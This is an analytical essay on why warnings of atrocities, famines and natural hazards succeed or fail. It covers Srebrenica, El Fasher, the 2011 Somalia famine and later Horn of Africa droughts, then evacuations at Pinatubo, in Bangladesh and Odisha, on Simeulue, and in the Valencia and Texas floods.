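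After NATO air strikes near Sarajevo in May, the Serbs had taken hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, and UN commanders were reluctant to provoke a repetition. The countries supplying the troops bore that risk, while the benefit of air strikes would have gone to the people of Srebrenica. Aircraft might not have saved the town, given the wooded terrain, the fog and the civilians near the targets. But from 6 to 11 July the commanders had a specific warning that grew clearer each day, so their delay was a Type B failure.

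### Whether anyone could have foreseen the massacre

Annan and the Dutch investigators disagreed about the massacre itself. In the United Nations report, Annan wrote of a failure to understand the Serbs' war aims. He argued that removing or killing the Muslim population was the purpose of the attacks on the safe areas, not a by-product, so UN officials should have expected atrocities if Srebrenica fell.

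The Dutch government had asked NIOD, the country's institute for war documentation, to investigate. NIOD (2002) found that the Dutch had sent the battalion believing that its presence alone would protect people. RFE/RL reported that the soldiers also had almost no intelligence about the warring sides and misplaced confidence in air strikes. NIOD thought the massacre had surprised everyone. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2002), NIOD called it more plausible that the Serbs had expected the Muslim soldiers to surrender, and had planned to screen the men for war criminals and deport the population. On this view, the order for mass murder came late. According to CBS News, the Dutch officers had seen a "danger of excesses" but had not expected mass murder.

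IWPR, a journalism organisation that covered the war crimes trials, said it was astonishing that the Dutch claimed to be surprised after a three-year siege. That criticism is fair about the attack, but it does not settle whether the Dutch should have foreseen the massacre. Serb forces had expelled Muslims from much of eastern Bosnia since 1992 and murdered many of them, so an observer in early July could reasonably have predicted expulsion and some killings. The execution of nearly every captured man was killing on a much larger scale, and no earlier attack in the war had ended that way.

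The evidence changed quickly once the Serbs held the town. On 12 July they began separating the men from the women and children outside the Dutch base at Potočari, and the first killings followed that night. On 13 July the Dutch expelled the people sheltering inside the base, including about 350 men. That day the Serbs began killing captured men and boys by the hundred. The mass executions were still going on when a European Union negotiator met the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, on 14 July. Reports of atrocities began to surface only on 16 July.

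Dutch courts made a similar distinction between what the soldiers could have known before and after the town fell. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity from lawsuits. In 2013 it held the Dutch state liable for the deaths of three men the battalion sent away from the base. In 2014 the district court in The Hague extended liability to the men expelled on 13 July, because by then the soldiers should have recognised the danger to them. The courts did not hold the state liable for the fall of the town or for the thousands of victims who had never been inside the base.

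An appeal court estimated that the men would have had a 30 per cent chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay, and held the state liable for that share of their families' losses. In 2019 the Supreme Court reduced the figure to 10 per cent, because the Serbs would probably have taken the men anyway. The figure is a rough judgement, but the court still gave some value to a small chance of saving someone, as the cost-loss rule does.

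Until 12 July, the failure to prevent the massacre was thus largely a failure to foresee it. By the afternoon of 13 July, the failure to protect the men inside the base was a failure to respond to warning. To help most of the others, a response had to come earlier, when the warning was of an attack and an expulsion rather than a massacre.

### El Fasher in 2025

The fall of El Fasher in Sudan is much harder to excuse as a failure of foresight. The city was the army's last stronghold in the western region of Darfur. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army since April 2023, besieged it for about 18 months. The RSF had already shown what it might do there. UN experts reported estimates that in 2023 it and allied militias had killed 10,000 to 15,000 people in El Geneina, another city in Darfur, many of them because they were ethnic Masalit. In January 2025 the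 American government formally accused the RSF of genocide.

Warnings about El Fasher were public and unusually specific. In August 2025 Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab published satellite images of earth walls that the RSF was building around the city, which would trap anyone trying to leave. On 2 October the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for action to prevent large-scale, ethnically driven atrocities there. About 260,000 civilians were still inside. The RSF took the city on 26 October, and the UN human rights office later documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days.

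Governments responded mostly with words. In June 2024 the Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege, but provided no means of enforcement. That autumn UN investigators called for a force to protect civilians. Sudan's government rejected the idea, and Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that the conditions for such a force did not exist. In November 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire and the protection of civilians. UN experts and others have accused the United Arab Emirates of arming the RSF, which the Emirates deny. Many governments were reluctant to confront the Emirates, an important trading and security partner.

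National interests, the burdens of intervention and the limits of mandates all discouraged action, and it is hard to say which mattered most. A protection force would have had to fight its way into a besieged city, possibly without the consent of either side. Pressing the RSF's alleged suppliers or imposing sanctions earlier would have been far less demanding, although nobody can be sure they would have worked. Britain's aid watchdog found that British officials had considered four options for preventing atrocities in Sudan and chosen the least ambitious, partly because they lacked money and staff. Britain came closer to deliberately choosing inaction than Washington did in April 1994.

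The governments that never considered even the less demanding measures had warning about El Fasher but did not respond to it. They did not know when the city would fall, but they knew the place, the attacker and the likely victims, and they had more than a year to prepare. Satellites had also solved a problem from 1994, when observers could not see what was happening outside Rwanda's capital. Despite this better evidence, most governments still judged that the danger to El Fasher did not justify the burden of acting.

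## Famine warnings and the delayed response in Somalia in 2011

Governments had 11 months of warnings before the United Nations declared a famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011, yet donors sent little extra money until after the declaration. The crisis killed an estimated 258,000 people, about half of them children under five. A warning of famine should be easier for governments to respond to than a warning of massacre, because a famine takes months to develop and feeding people abroad is usually cheaper and less dangerous than sending soldiers to protect them.

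### How a famine warning system works

The American government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 after a famine in Ethiopia. In Somalia it works with the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization runs. Analysts use satellite data to estimate rainfall and the condition of crops and pasture, often months before a harvest. They track prices and wages to see whether poor households can still buy food. In nutrition surveys, field staff measure children and ask families about recent deaths.

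Prices matter because many Somali families buy much of their grain. In Bay region, the price of red sorghum rose by 240 per cent between June 2010 and June 2011, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. At the new price, an unchanged day's wage would buy only 29 per cent as much sorghum.

Analysts then build scenarios from assumptions about the coming rains, prices, fighting and aid, and estimate how many households would run short of food over the next several months. To make the results comparable between places, they use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale that UN agencies, charities and governments share.

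| Phase | Name | Acutely malnourished children | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | under 5% | under 0.5 |
| 2 | Stressed | 5–10% | under 0.5 |
| 3 | Crisis | 10–15% | 0.5–1 |
| 4 | Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 |
| 5 | Famine | 30% or more | 2 or more |

An area is in famine when it passes both Phase 5 thresholds in the table and at least 20 per cent of its households face an extreme lack of food. In a district of 100,000 people, the death threshold is 20 deaths a day. Analysts can use the scale to project a famine in the coming months, but when they find that a famine is already under way, people are already dying in large numbers.

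The finding also lags behind the deaths, because the Somali surveys covered the previous three months. Among farming and herding families in Bay, the July 2011 survey found 1.1 deaths per 10,000 people per day, well below the threshold. The August survey found 2.2, and the UN declared a famine there in September.

### The warnings and the money

Between August 2010 and the declaration, the two warning services produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies, according to Bailey's 2012 report for the London think tank Chatham House, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*. The timeline below shows the main warnings alongside donors' contributions to the UN's appeal for Somalia and later estimates of excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected without the crisis).

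| Date | Warning or declaration | Funding for the appeal | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET first warns of drought | 2011 appeal not yet open | none detected |
| December 2010 | A regional group calls for early action to protect livelihoods | low | rising since October |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of localised famine if the worst case comes about | little change | rising |
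| May–June 2011 | Analysts report that the worst case is coming about | little change | over 20,000 a month |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle | $309 million in total | near their peak |
| 20 August 2011 | The UN has added more areas | $625 million in total | about 30,000 a month |

Donors gave an average of about $45 million a month before the famine declaration and $316 million in the month after it. The March alert was a good strategic warning and close to a tactical one, since it named the region, the season and the event that would turn the crisis into famine. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, notes that even average rains would have left food supplies critical until May or June. Donors therefore had reason to send some aid regardless of the rains.

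These warnings were also not routine, although one aid worker told Bailey that "the map of Somalia is painted red every year". In 2012, after a failed harvest in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, some charities and European officials spoke of possible famine. FEWS NET expected nothing worse than Phase 3, and no famine followed.

### How many people died before the declaration

Because Somalia does not register deaths systematically, Checchi and Robinson (2013) drew on 205 surveys carried out since 2007 for *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*. For places and months without a survey, they used a statistical model to predict the death rate from food prices, wages, armed conflict, epidemics and the presence of aid. From the estimated total, they then subtracted the deaths they would have expected if families' purchasing power had not fallen and hunger had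 not set off epidemics.

Checchi and Robinson estimated that there were 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, or 4.6 per cent of the population. The margin of error, from 244,000 to 273,000, assumes that the definition of normal mortality behind this estimate is right. Two other definitions gave central estimates of 164,000 and 196,000, and the lowest plausible figure across all three was 143,000. They thought 258,000 the most credible estimate because its definition allowed normal mortality to differ between regions and ways of life.

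About 30,000 people a month died between May and August 2011, according to UNHCR's *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children*. At that rate, roughly 79,000 people, or 31 per cent of the total, died between 1 May and the declaration of famine on 20 July. Aid agencies often say that half of the victims had died by the declaration. That would require an average of about 7,000 excess deaths a month from October 2010 to April 2011. This is plausible, but surveys covered little of that period, so estimates of the early deaths come mostly from the model.

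The missing surveys also help explain the delay. The first survey round of the year took place in June and July, so anyone who wanted to see death rates before acting had to wait until the famine was near its peak. Checchi and Robinson recommend holding that round between February and April instead.

### Why the aid came late

Some donors were waiting for certainty. Bailey interviewed 30 donor, aid and early-warning staff and found that officials were more afraid of being blamed for spending money on a crisis that never came than for acting late. This is a version of the governor's payoff problem. One donor said that FEWS NET's February warning about the rains was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors responded to figures on deaths and malnutrition, which forecasters seldom predict.

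The fear of wasting money on a false alarm looks excessive beside the estimated savings from early action. A study for the British government estimated that a single emergency response to drought in southern Ethiopia would cost $1,614 million, and early action $209 million. If early action removed the need for the emergency response, it would save money whenever the chance of a crisis was above 13 per cent. In Wajir, a district of northern Kenya, the estimates were $257 million and $85 million, so the threshold was 33 per cent. These are modelled costs for two countries with working governments, so they may not hold for Somalia. They also leave out the value of the lives saved, which would lower both thresholds.

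But caution about uncertain forecasts cannot be the whole explanation, because the same drought struck Ethiopia and Kenya. An evaluation for the IASC, the committee that coordinates UN agencies and charities in emergencies, found that aid reached most people in those two countries in time but failed to prevent famine in Somalia. Bailey thinks the response was late in all three countries, but donors' general caution would still not explain why Somalia fared much worse.

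One difference was American law. The United States had listed al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that controlled most of southern Somalia, as a foreign terrorist organisation, and aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached it. Aid to the region halved between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States cut its share. In an interview for Tufts Now's *Unnatural Disaster*, the famine researcher Daniel Maxwell said that some agencies worried so much about the legal and reputational risks that they withdrew from places they could still reach. The United States partly relaxed its restrictions after the famine declaration, so it could presumably have relaxed them in March.

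American law explains the low level of aid better than it explains the failure to react to the warnings, since the cuts began two years before the first warning. It also means that the inaction was partly a considered choice. Maxwell says that governments clearly put counter-terrorism ahead of humanitarian aid. Bailey considers the possibility that donors withheld food to weaken al-Shabaab, but calls it unproven. If officials weighed the danger of famine against the danger of feeding an enemy, few seem to have said so at the time.

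Al-Shabaab obstructed aid as well. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) left southern Somalia in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) reports that some analysts thought famine might have been unavoidable even if the money had come earlier.

That view is probably too pessimistic. Seal and Bailey (2013) point out in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* that the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent and Islamic charities kept some access throughout. Al-Shabaab's largest expulsion, of 16 UN agencies and charities, came in November 2011, so it cannot explain a delay that ended in July. Agencies also expanded their work after the famine declaration, while al-Shabaab still held much of the south. But the groups with access were too small to replace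 WFP, and al-Shabaab reportedly stopped some people from leaving in search of food.

Agencies could have avoided some of these obstacles by sending money instead of food. Somali money-transfer companies had agents in most communities, and traders were better than aid workers at getting goods across front lines. WFP argued against cash payments even after it had left the area. Its country offices earned a margin on the value of the food they delivered, which gave them a reason to prefer food. The group of agencies that WFP led on food aid did not meet in the last five months of 2010. It met twice in early 2011 and not again until just before the famine declaration.

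Opponents of cash feared that families would spend it on things other than food and that it would push food prices even higher. According to Maxwell, families spent it overwhelmingly on food and on repaying debts, most of which came from buying food, and it did not drive up prices. The agencies' slowness therefore mattered a good deal, because cash was the response least dependent on al-Shabaab's permission. But the agencies could not have paid for a large cash programme from existing funds, and they did not ask donors for more because they thought a larger appeal was politically unrealistic.

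The obstacles reinforced one another. Counter-terrorism law discouraged agencies from asking for more money, so donors did not have to refuse a larger request. Agencies' ties to Western governments made al-Shabaab more likely to expel them. In *When early warning is not enough*, Hillbruner and Moloney, who worked for the two warning services, conclude that preventable crises will continue without incentives for early action, however good the warnings are (FEWS NET's 2012 summary of their article). In *Famine in Somalia*, Maxwell and Majid (2016) also blame the slow response for turning drought and rising food prices into famine. The sudden increase in funding in July does not show which obstacle mattered most, because the famine declaration brought proof of deaths, television coverage and a relaxation of American rules at almost the same time.

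Hillbruner later suggested that the "normalization of crisis" also delayed the response. In The Week's *How famine killed 133,000 kids in Somalia*, he says that outsiders had become used to levels of hunger in Somalia that they would not have accepted elsewhere. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

### The droughts of 2016–17 and 2021–23

When the rains failed again in 2016, donors moved much faster. FEWS NET warned in January 2017 that famine was possible, and the following month the UN asked for $825 million to prevent it. By early May donors had given about $600 million, roughly twice what the 2011 appeal had raised by 20 July. No famine followed, but *Retrospective estimation of mortality in Somalia, 2014-2018* (Warsame, Frison and colleagues, 2020) estimates that there were about 45,000 excess deaths in the crisis.

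Memories of 2011 probably made donors more receptive, but other conditions had changed too. Al-Shabaab had lost Mogadishu and most of the larger southern towns, so hungry people could walk to places where agencies worked. Agencies also used cash much more. World grain prices were lower than in 2011, which would have reduced deaths even without faster aid. The comparison supports early funding but doesn't show how much of the difference was due to it.

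Donors were slower in the next drought, which began in late 2020 and lasted for five failed rainy seasons. By April 2022 they had met less than 5 per cent of that year's $1.5 billion appeal. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had diverted attention and raised the price of wheat. The United States provided large sums from the summer onwards. In September IPC analysts projected famine in the southern districts of Baidoa and Burhakaba from October to December.

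Deaths there stayed below the famine threshold. Judged by outcome, the projection was a false alarm, but aid increased while it was in force, so it may have helped to prevent the famine. A study for the Somali government, the World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that the drought still caused 43,000 excess deaths in 2022, about half of them among young children. A crisis can thus kill tens of thousands of people without any area meeting the definition of famine, and donors who wait for Phase 5 might never respond to it.

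### The warning system after the 2025 aid cuts

FEWS NET depended on a single government, the United States, for its funding. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid. By the end of the month the service had stopped work and its website was offline, which cut off access to decades of past reports. It returned in stages from the middle of the year, after the government had closed USAID, the agency that had funded it.

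The IPC continued because many organisations share the work, but it lost an independent check during the famine in Sudan. The cuts also ended American funding for a large international programme of household surveys, a source of data on child nutrition.

It is hard to trace any one death to a missing FEWS NET report, because funding for the response fell at the same time. WFP cut the number of Somalis receiving its emergency food from 1.1 million in August 2025 to about 350,000 in November. Better forecasts would have been of limited use to an agency that could not feed the people it already knew were hungry. Maxwell has since warned in *Africa’s Greater Horn region is facing a looming polycrisis* that conflict, high prices, disease and a strengthening El Niño together threaten the region again.

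Reliance on one funder had already caused another problem. In December 2024 FEWS NET published a warning about famine in northern Gaza. The American ambassador to Israel publicly criticised its population figures as out of date, American officials asked for a retraction, and FEWS NET withdrew the report. The criticism may have been fair, since people had been leaving the area. But analysts may become reluctant to issue warnings if their funder can have them removed, which is a form of the politicisation that Kent feared.

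### Late knowledge and blocked access in Gaza and Sudan

Faster surveys should help when governments respond late because they lack information, but will help much less when an army is keeping food out. Somalia had both problems, while Gaza in 2025 comes closer to a case of blocked access alone.

Israel stopped all supplies from entering Gaza on 2 March 2025 and let in only limited amounts from 19 May. In April WFP said it had enough food waiting outside to feed a million people for up to four months. IPC analysts warned on 12 May that the whole territory was at risk of famine, and on 22 August they found famine in the area around Gaza City. Neither money nor warning was the main thing lacking. More food came in after a ceasefire in October, and in December the analysts found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

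Israel rejected the August finding and disputed its evidence. The analysts had relied on measurements of children's arms instead of their weight and height, and had partly inferred the death rate because they thought many deaths went unrecorded. Both methods comply with IPC rules but left more room for argument than the Somali surveys had. The dispute was about whether Gaza had crossed the Phase 5 thresholds, but the case for letting in food did not depend on that.

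In Sudan, the fighting kept out surveyors as well as food. In February 2024, Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that a child was dying every two hours in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people near El Fasher. An IPC committee did not confirm famine there until 1 August. Sudan's government rejected that finding, and in December it withdrew from the IPC system just before the committee reported famine in more areas. With better access for surveyors, the committee could have confirmed the first famine several months earlier. But few aid convoys reached Zamzam even after the committee confirmed the famine.

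Famine in El Fasher itself was confirmed on 3 November 2025, about a week after the Rapid Support Forces captured the city. Analysts had projected in December 2024 that famine would occur there. Earlier confirmation would probably have changed little unless someone had persuaded or forced the besieging troops to let food through.

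## Hazard warnings that got people out of the way in time

People in the path of a cyclone, flood or eruption can often escape, unlike the people of El Fasher, whom an armed force had trapped in a famine. Warnings of natural hazards have saved many thousands of lives. Comparing these successes with failures in which forecasters also gave warning helps to show what is needed besides a warning.

### How people decide whether to move

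*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) draws on decades of disaster research to describe the steps between a warning and a household's response. People must first receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. Then they ask whether the threat is real, whether it will affect them, what they could do about it and whether they have to do it now. When they are unsure, they look for more information, often by checking with someone else.

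Some of the evidence for the early steps comes from cases where they failed. When a tornado hit Saragosa, Texas, in 1987, warnings on English-language radio did not reach residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Studies of many disasters show that people check a warning before they act on it, sometimes contacting several others over minutes or hours. Confirming the warning can make people more likely to follow the advice, but checking delays them, and if the warning is vague they may keep checking until it is too late to leave.

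Researchers have found that people are more likely to respond to floods, hurricanes, eruptions and nuclear accidents if they believe the threat is real. In most studies, people who expected to be hurt or to lose property were also more likely to evacuate. Perceived risk has a weaker link to long-term precautions, such as preparing for an earthquake, and in several studies it made no difference to them.

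People are also more likely to take precautions they think will work. Cost and effort had only small, statistically insignificant effects in the studies that Lindell and Perry review, perhaps because most of the precautions were cheap. In telephone surveys near petrochemical plants, people's views of the protective action and of what others expected predicted their decisions, but their view of the threat did not. Some people want to leave but have no car, or will not go until the whole family is together.

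Most of this evidence is correlational, and much of it comes from interviews with survivors. People also don't always follow the steps in order, and may obey a highly trusted official at once without asking anything. The model works best as a list of places where a warning can fail. Panic is rare, so fear of causing it is usually a poor reason to delay a warning.

### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for about 500 years when steam explosions broke out on 2 April 1991. The Aeta, an indigenous people living on its slopes, and a missionary nun reported the explosions to PHIVOLCS, the national volcano institute. It soon recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km of the summit, and about 5,000 people moved into camps. A team from the US Geological Survey (USGS) joined PHIVOLCS three weeks later.

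*Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, the scientists' own account by Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, describes how few people believed them. Many residents did not know they lived near a volcano. Some suspected the scientists of grabbing land or working for the American military, which was then negotiating to keep its bases nearby. The scientists were determined to avoid another Nevado del Ruiz, where officials had a sound hazard map but did not act on it in time.

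They simplified their message into five alert levels, which civil and military officials could tie to their own plans. They used the deposits of past eruptions to map the areas that avalanches of hot ash and gas could reach, and Clark Air Base lay at the edge. They also showed a video, made after the Nevado del Ruiz eruption, of what eruptions do to people and houses. Audiences ranged from villagers to President Corazon Aquino. Most first reacted with shock or disbelief, but the video gradually won over some sceptics. Newhall (2021) recalls in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* also showing it to the commanders of American forces in the Pacific, to get approval for Clark to evacuate if necessary.

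On 7 June PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 4, meaning an eruption was possible within 24 hours. When a day passed without an explosion, journalists complained that the prediction was wrong. On 9 June PHIVOLCS raised the alert to level 5, partly because observers mistook a cloud of ash for a more dangerous avalanche. The mistake persuaded more people to leave. On 10 June American commanders moved 14,500 people out of Clark, and the mayor of the neighbouring city accused them of causing panic. Large explosions on 12 June convinced most of the remaining doubters. By the evening of 14 June another 45,000 to 50,000 people were in evacuation camps, and the next day the volcano produced one of the largest eruptions of the century.

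The eruption killed 200 to 400 people, depending on the count. Most died when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon, a danger the warnings had not stressed. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) estimates that the forecasts saved 5,000 to 20,000 lives. That estimate comes from the agencies that made the forecasts, and some people would have fled without a forecast. But about 20,000 Aeta lived on the slopes, where the eruption devastated their villages, and all but about 20 got out.

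Evacuating, housing and feeding people cost about $40 million, and the warnings saved at least $250 million in property, much of it military aircraft. Counting only property, acting was worthwhile under the cost-loss rule if the chance of a large eruption was above 16 per cent. Adding 5,000 lives at $100,000 each, the lowest value USGS mentions, lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. Including lost harvests and trade would raise the threshold somewhat.

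A false alarm would also have hurt the scientists personally. Newhall thinks that PHIVOLCS's director, Raymundo Punongbayan, could have lost his job, as a Philippine weather forecaster had lost his for a lesser error. Until the end of May, the magma could still have stalled underground, which would have made the warnings look foolish. The volcano's steady escalation also helped. Richard Hoblitt, one of the American scientists, told Live Science that the pace was "just about right for people to react to it".

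Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues surveyed 234 residents after the eruption for *People's Response to Eruption Warning*. They found that 86 per cent had received an evacuation order, but nearly a third of those received it two or more days late. Of all the residents surveyed, 58 per cent left when told to, 11 per cent left earlier or without an order, 23 per cent delayed, and 6 per cent sent only some of the household or let members go back. People who delayed said that the eruption would not reach them, that they could not leave their crops at harvest time, that they had no transport, or that their god would protect them. These answers fit the model's later steps well, since some people did not think the threat applied to them, and others could not leave or thought they would lose too much by leaving.

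Communities belonging to an Aeta organisation called LAKAS did best, with everyone receiving the warning and responding appropriately. They had seen the video, but LAKAS members had also reported the first explosions, so they were probably more alert to begin with.

### Cyclones in Bangladesh and Odisha

People living near Pinatubo had to learn about the danger from the volcano in ten weeks. People around the Bay of Bengal face cyclones every few years, and governments there have had decades to improve.

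| Cyclone | Deaths | Warning and shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) | 300,000–500,000 | Forecasters saw the storm but could not reach most people on the coast |
| 1991, Bangladesh | about 139,000 | Many people heard warnings, but there were too few usable shelters |
| 1999, Odisha, India | about 10,000 | The state had about two dozen purpose-built shelters |
| Sidr, 2007, Bangladesh | 3,400–4,200 | Volunteers spread the warning; there were about 1,500 shelters |
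| Nargis, 2008, Myanmar | about 140,000 | Forecasts came days ahead, but few people moved |
| Phailin, 2013, Odisha | about 45 | Officials moved about a million people |
| Amphan, 2020, Bangladesh | 26 | Officials moved more than two million people |

According to Hurricanes: Science and Society, meteorologists knew in 1970 that the storm was coming but had no means of telling most people in the Ganges delta, many of whom were asleep when the sea came in. The Red Crescent then built up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers carry warnings from village to village by megaphone. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) gives their number as more than 20,000. But in 1991 flooding left only two in five shelters usable, so warnings were of limited use to people with nowhere to go.

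Before Cyclone Sidr, volunteers and local people walked through coastal villages urging their neighbours to go to concrete shelters. More than three-quarters of the 257 survivors later interviewed in four of the worst-hit districts had known of the warnings and evacuation orders. Some stayed at home because of the state of the shelters or the wording of the message. Haque and colleagues also cite fear of losing property and memories of earlier false warnings.

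Paul (2009), in *Why relatively fewer people died?*, compares Sidr with the 1991 storm, which was of similar strength, and reports that most observers credit forecasts, warnings and evacuation for Sidr's lower death toll. Geography also contributed. Yee (2007), in *Storm warning system pays off*, points out that Sidr came ashore over the Sundarbans mangrove forest instead of the crowded east coast. Comparing any two storms is risky, because the tide, the height of the surge and the number of people living in its path can matter more than the wind. Haque and colleagues list the same wind speed for the cyclones of 1991 and 1997, yet the second killed 410 people, a 300-fold fall. Bangladesh had built shelters in between, but six years of building can hardly explain all of that fall.

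The same caution applies to Odisha, because Phailin was a somewhat weaker storm than the 1999 cyclone, with a much lower surge, and would have killed fewer people in any case. After 1999 the state set up a disaster agency, built shelters and held regular drills. Before Phailin, forecasters gave about four days' notice and officials started moving people well before landfall. Phailin killed about 45 people, compared with 10,000 in 1999, and with a gap that large it is hard to believe the evacuation made little difference.

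### Simeulue and Kamchatka

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra set off the deadliest tsunami on record, killing about 228,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Scientists at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii recognised the danger within 15 minutes. They had no arrangements for alerting Indian Ocean countries, so they spent the night trying to find someone to call.

Even a perfect official warning system would have been too slow for Simeulue, the inhabited island closest to the epicentre, where the first waves arrived about eight minutes after the shaking. Dengler (2024), in *Remembering the Indian Ocean tsunami twenty years later*, reports that only seven of the island's more than 75,000 people died. In most of the places her team studied on the Sumatran coast, at least 80 per cent of the population died. The islanders had learned from *smong*, an oral tradition about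 a tsunami in 1907, to run to the hills after a strong earthquake without waiting for confirmation.

Some of the difference was due to geography. *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that waves averaged only about 3 metres in the more populous south, and hills were close by. But everyone survived in the northern village of Langi, where waves more than 10 metres high destroyed the settlement.

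Nearly all of Simeulue's evacuations were false alarms by the usual definition. Earthquakes sent people uphill every two or three years, which comes to about 40 evacuations between 1907 and 2004 for one tsunami on that scale. Villagers told Dengler that they kept going because each earthquake was a chance to practise. Studies of American tornadoes have produced conflicting evidence on whether false alarms weaken people's response. On Simeulue, false alarms seem to have kept people in the habit of evacuating, perhaps because they didn't blame a forecaster and the walk was little trouble.

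After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, on 30 July 2025, official centres around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings within minutes. Japan advised about two million people to evacuate, and Chile moved about 1.4 million. The waves were small in both countries, and a woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff as she was evacuating. In the Russian port of Severo-Kurilsk, much closer to the epicentre, several metres of water flooded the harbour, but residents had gone to higher ground and nobody died. A tsunami in 1952 had killed more than 2,000 people there, and the Soviet authorities rebuilt the town higher up, so residents were already safer before the 2025 evacuation.

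### Blatten, 2025

In May 2025 rock began falling from a mountain onto the Birch glacier, above the Swiss village of Blatten. The weight of the rock pushed the ice downhill faster and faster. Specialists measured the movement, and by 19 May the local authorities had ordered all 300 or so residents to leave, with their livestock. On 28 May the glacier collapsed and buried most of the village. One man, who was outside the evacuated area, died.

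As at Pinatubo, the danger escalated over days and people could see that something was wrong. The decision was also far easier, because moving 300 people in a rich country for a few weeks costs little, and a single local command received the measurements and gave the order. The Swiss authorities deserve credit for acting nine days early, but the case is weak evidence of what they would have done if the village had been a city.

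### Valencia and the Texas Hill Country

Spain and the United States have much better weather services than Bangladesh had in 1991, and both lost many people to floods that forecasters had warned about.

| | Valencia, Spain, 29 October 2024 | Kerr County, Texas, 3–4 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Warnings of heavy rain in the preceding days | Flood watch at 1:18 p.m. on 3 July |
| Urgent warning | Red warning, the highest level, at about 7:30 a.m. | Flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., raised to an emergency at 4:03 a.m. |
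| Who could alert phones | The regional government | The National Weather Service and county officials |
| When alerts went out | 8:11 p.m. | Weather Service alert at 1:14 a.m.; the county's own alert only after 4:22 a.m. |
| Deaths | about 230 in the province | more than 130 across central Texas, most in Kerr County |

In Valencia, more than 12 hours passed between the red warning and the message to phones. The regional government's emergency committee did not meet until 5 p.m. The regional president, Carlos Mazón, had been at a long lunch and joined the meeting only after the alert had gone out. His government blamed the river authority for failing to pass on measurements from the ravine that flooded the worst-hit towns. That failure, if it happened, may explain some of the delay in the late afternoon, but officials had known since the morning that the forecast was extreme. The University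 of Valencia had cancelled classes the evening before because of the same forecasts.

The alert also told people to avoid travelling, when those on the ground floor or in underground garages needed to go upstairs. Hardly any rain had fallen in several of the flooded towns, so residents couldn't tell for themselves that water was coming. By 8:11 p.m. many victims were already trapped or dead. Mazón announced his resignation a year later.

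The Texas warning reached phones earlier but was less effective than its timing suggests. It arrived in the middle of a holiday night, in valleys with patchy reception, and the flood watch had forecast much less rain than fell. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send a local alert, and they replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received it about an hour later and others only after 10 a.m. The river had meanwhile risen about 26 feet (8 metres) in 45 minutes. At Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, 27 campers and counsellors died.

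People nearby did better with the same forecast. At Mo-Ranch, another camp, a staff member saw the river rising at about 1 a.m., and the camp moved about 70 children and adults away from the water. Downstream in the town of Comfort, volunteer firefighters sounded recently upgraded sirens, and nobody there died. Comfort also had several more hours to prepare, so the sirens don't fully explain the outcome. Kerr County had considered a flood warning system years earlier but failed to win a grant of about $1 million for it.

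### The conditions these cases have in common

Experience of the hazard helps, but it is neither necessary nor enough. Nobody who evacuated from Pinatubo had seen it erupt before. Valencia, however, had already suffered a deadly flood in 1957, and a flood on the same Texas river had already killed ten teenagers leaving a camp in 1987.

Having an easy, familiar action to take is more important, though people also have to think of it at the right moment. Everyone who survived on Simeulue knew where to run, and coastal Bangladeshis knew which building to go to. In Valencia and Texas, safety was often just as close, up a flight of stairs or a short slope, but people had no clear instruction to go there while they still could.

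Blatten and Pinatubo differed from Valencia mainly in that it was clear who had authority. At Pinatubo, Punongbayan alone could set the alert level, and he was willing to do so before all his colleagues were sure. Kerr County's problem was less obvious. The Weather Service could send a warning, but nobody had made sure that someone local would wake people up. The problem didn't arise on Simeulue because no one there needed permission to run.

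Trusted messengers can be volunteers, nuns or grandparents as well as officials. They matter most where people would otherwise spend time checking a stranger's warning. At Pinatubo the scientists began as strangers and had about two months to earn some trust. Rehearsal mattered less there. Officials scheduled a communications test for 8 June, but the crisis pre-empted it. People on Simeulue had eight minutes, so they could only do what they had already practised.

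The less time a hazard leaves people to respond, the more they have to decide in advance. This conclusion fits the cases, but they are few and are well known mainly because of how they ended.

### Better forecasts or better preparation

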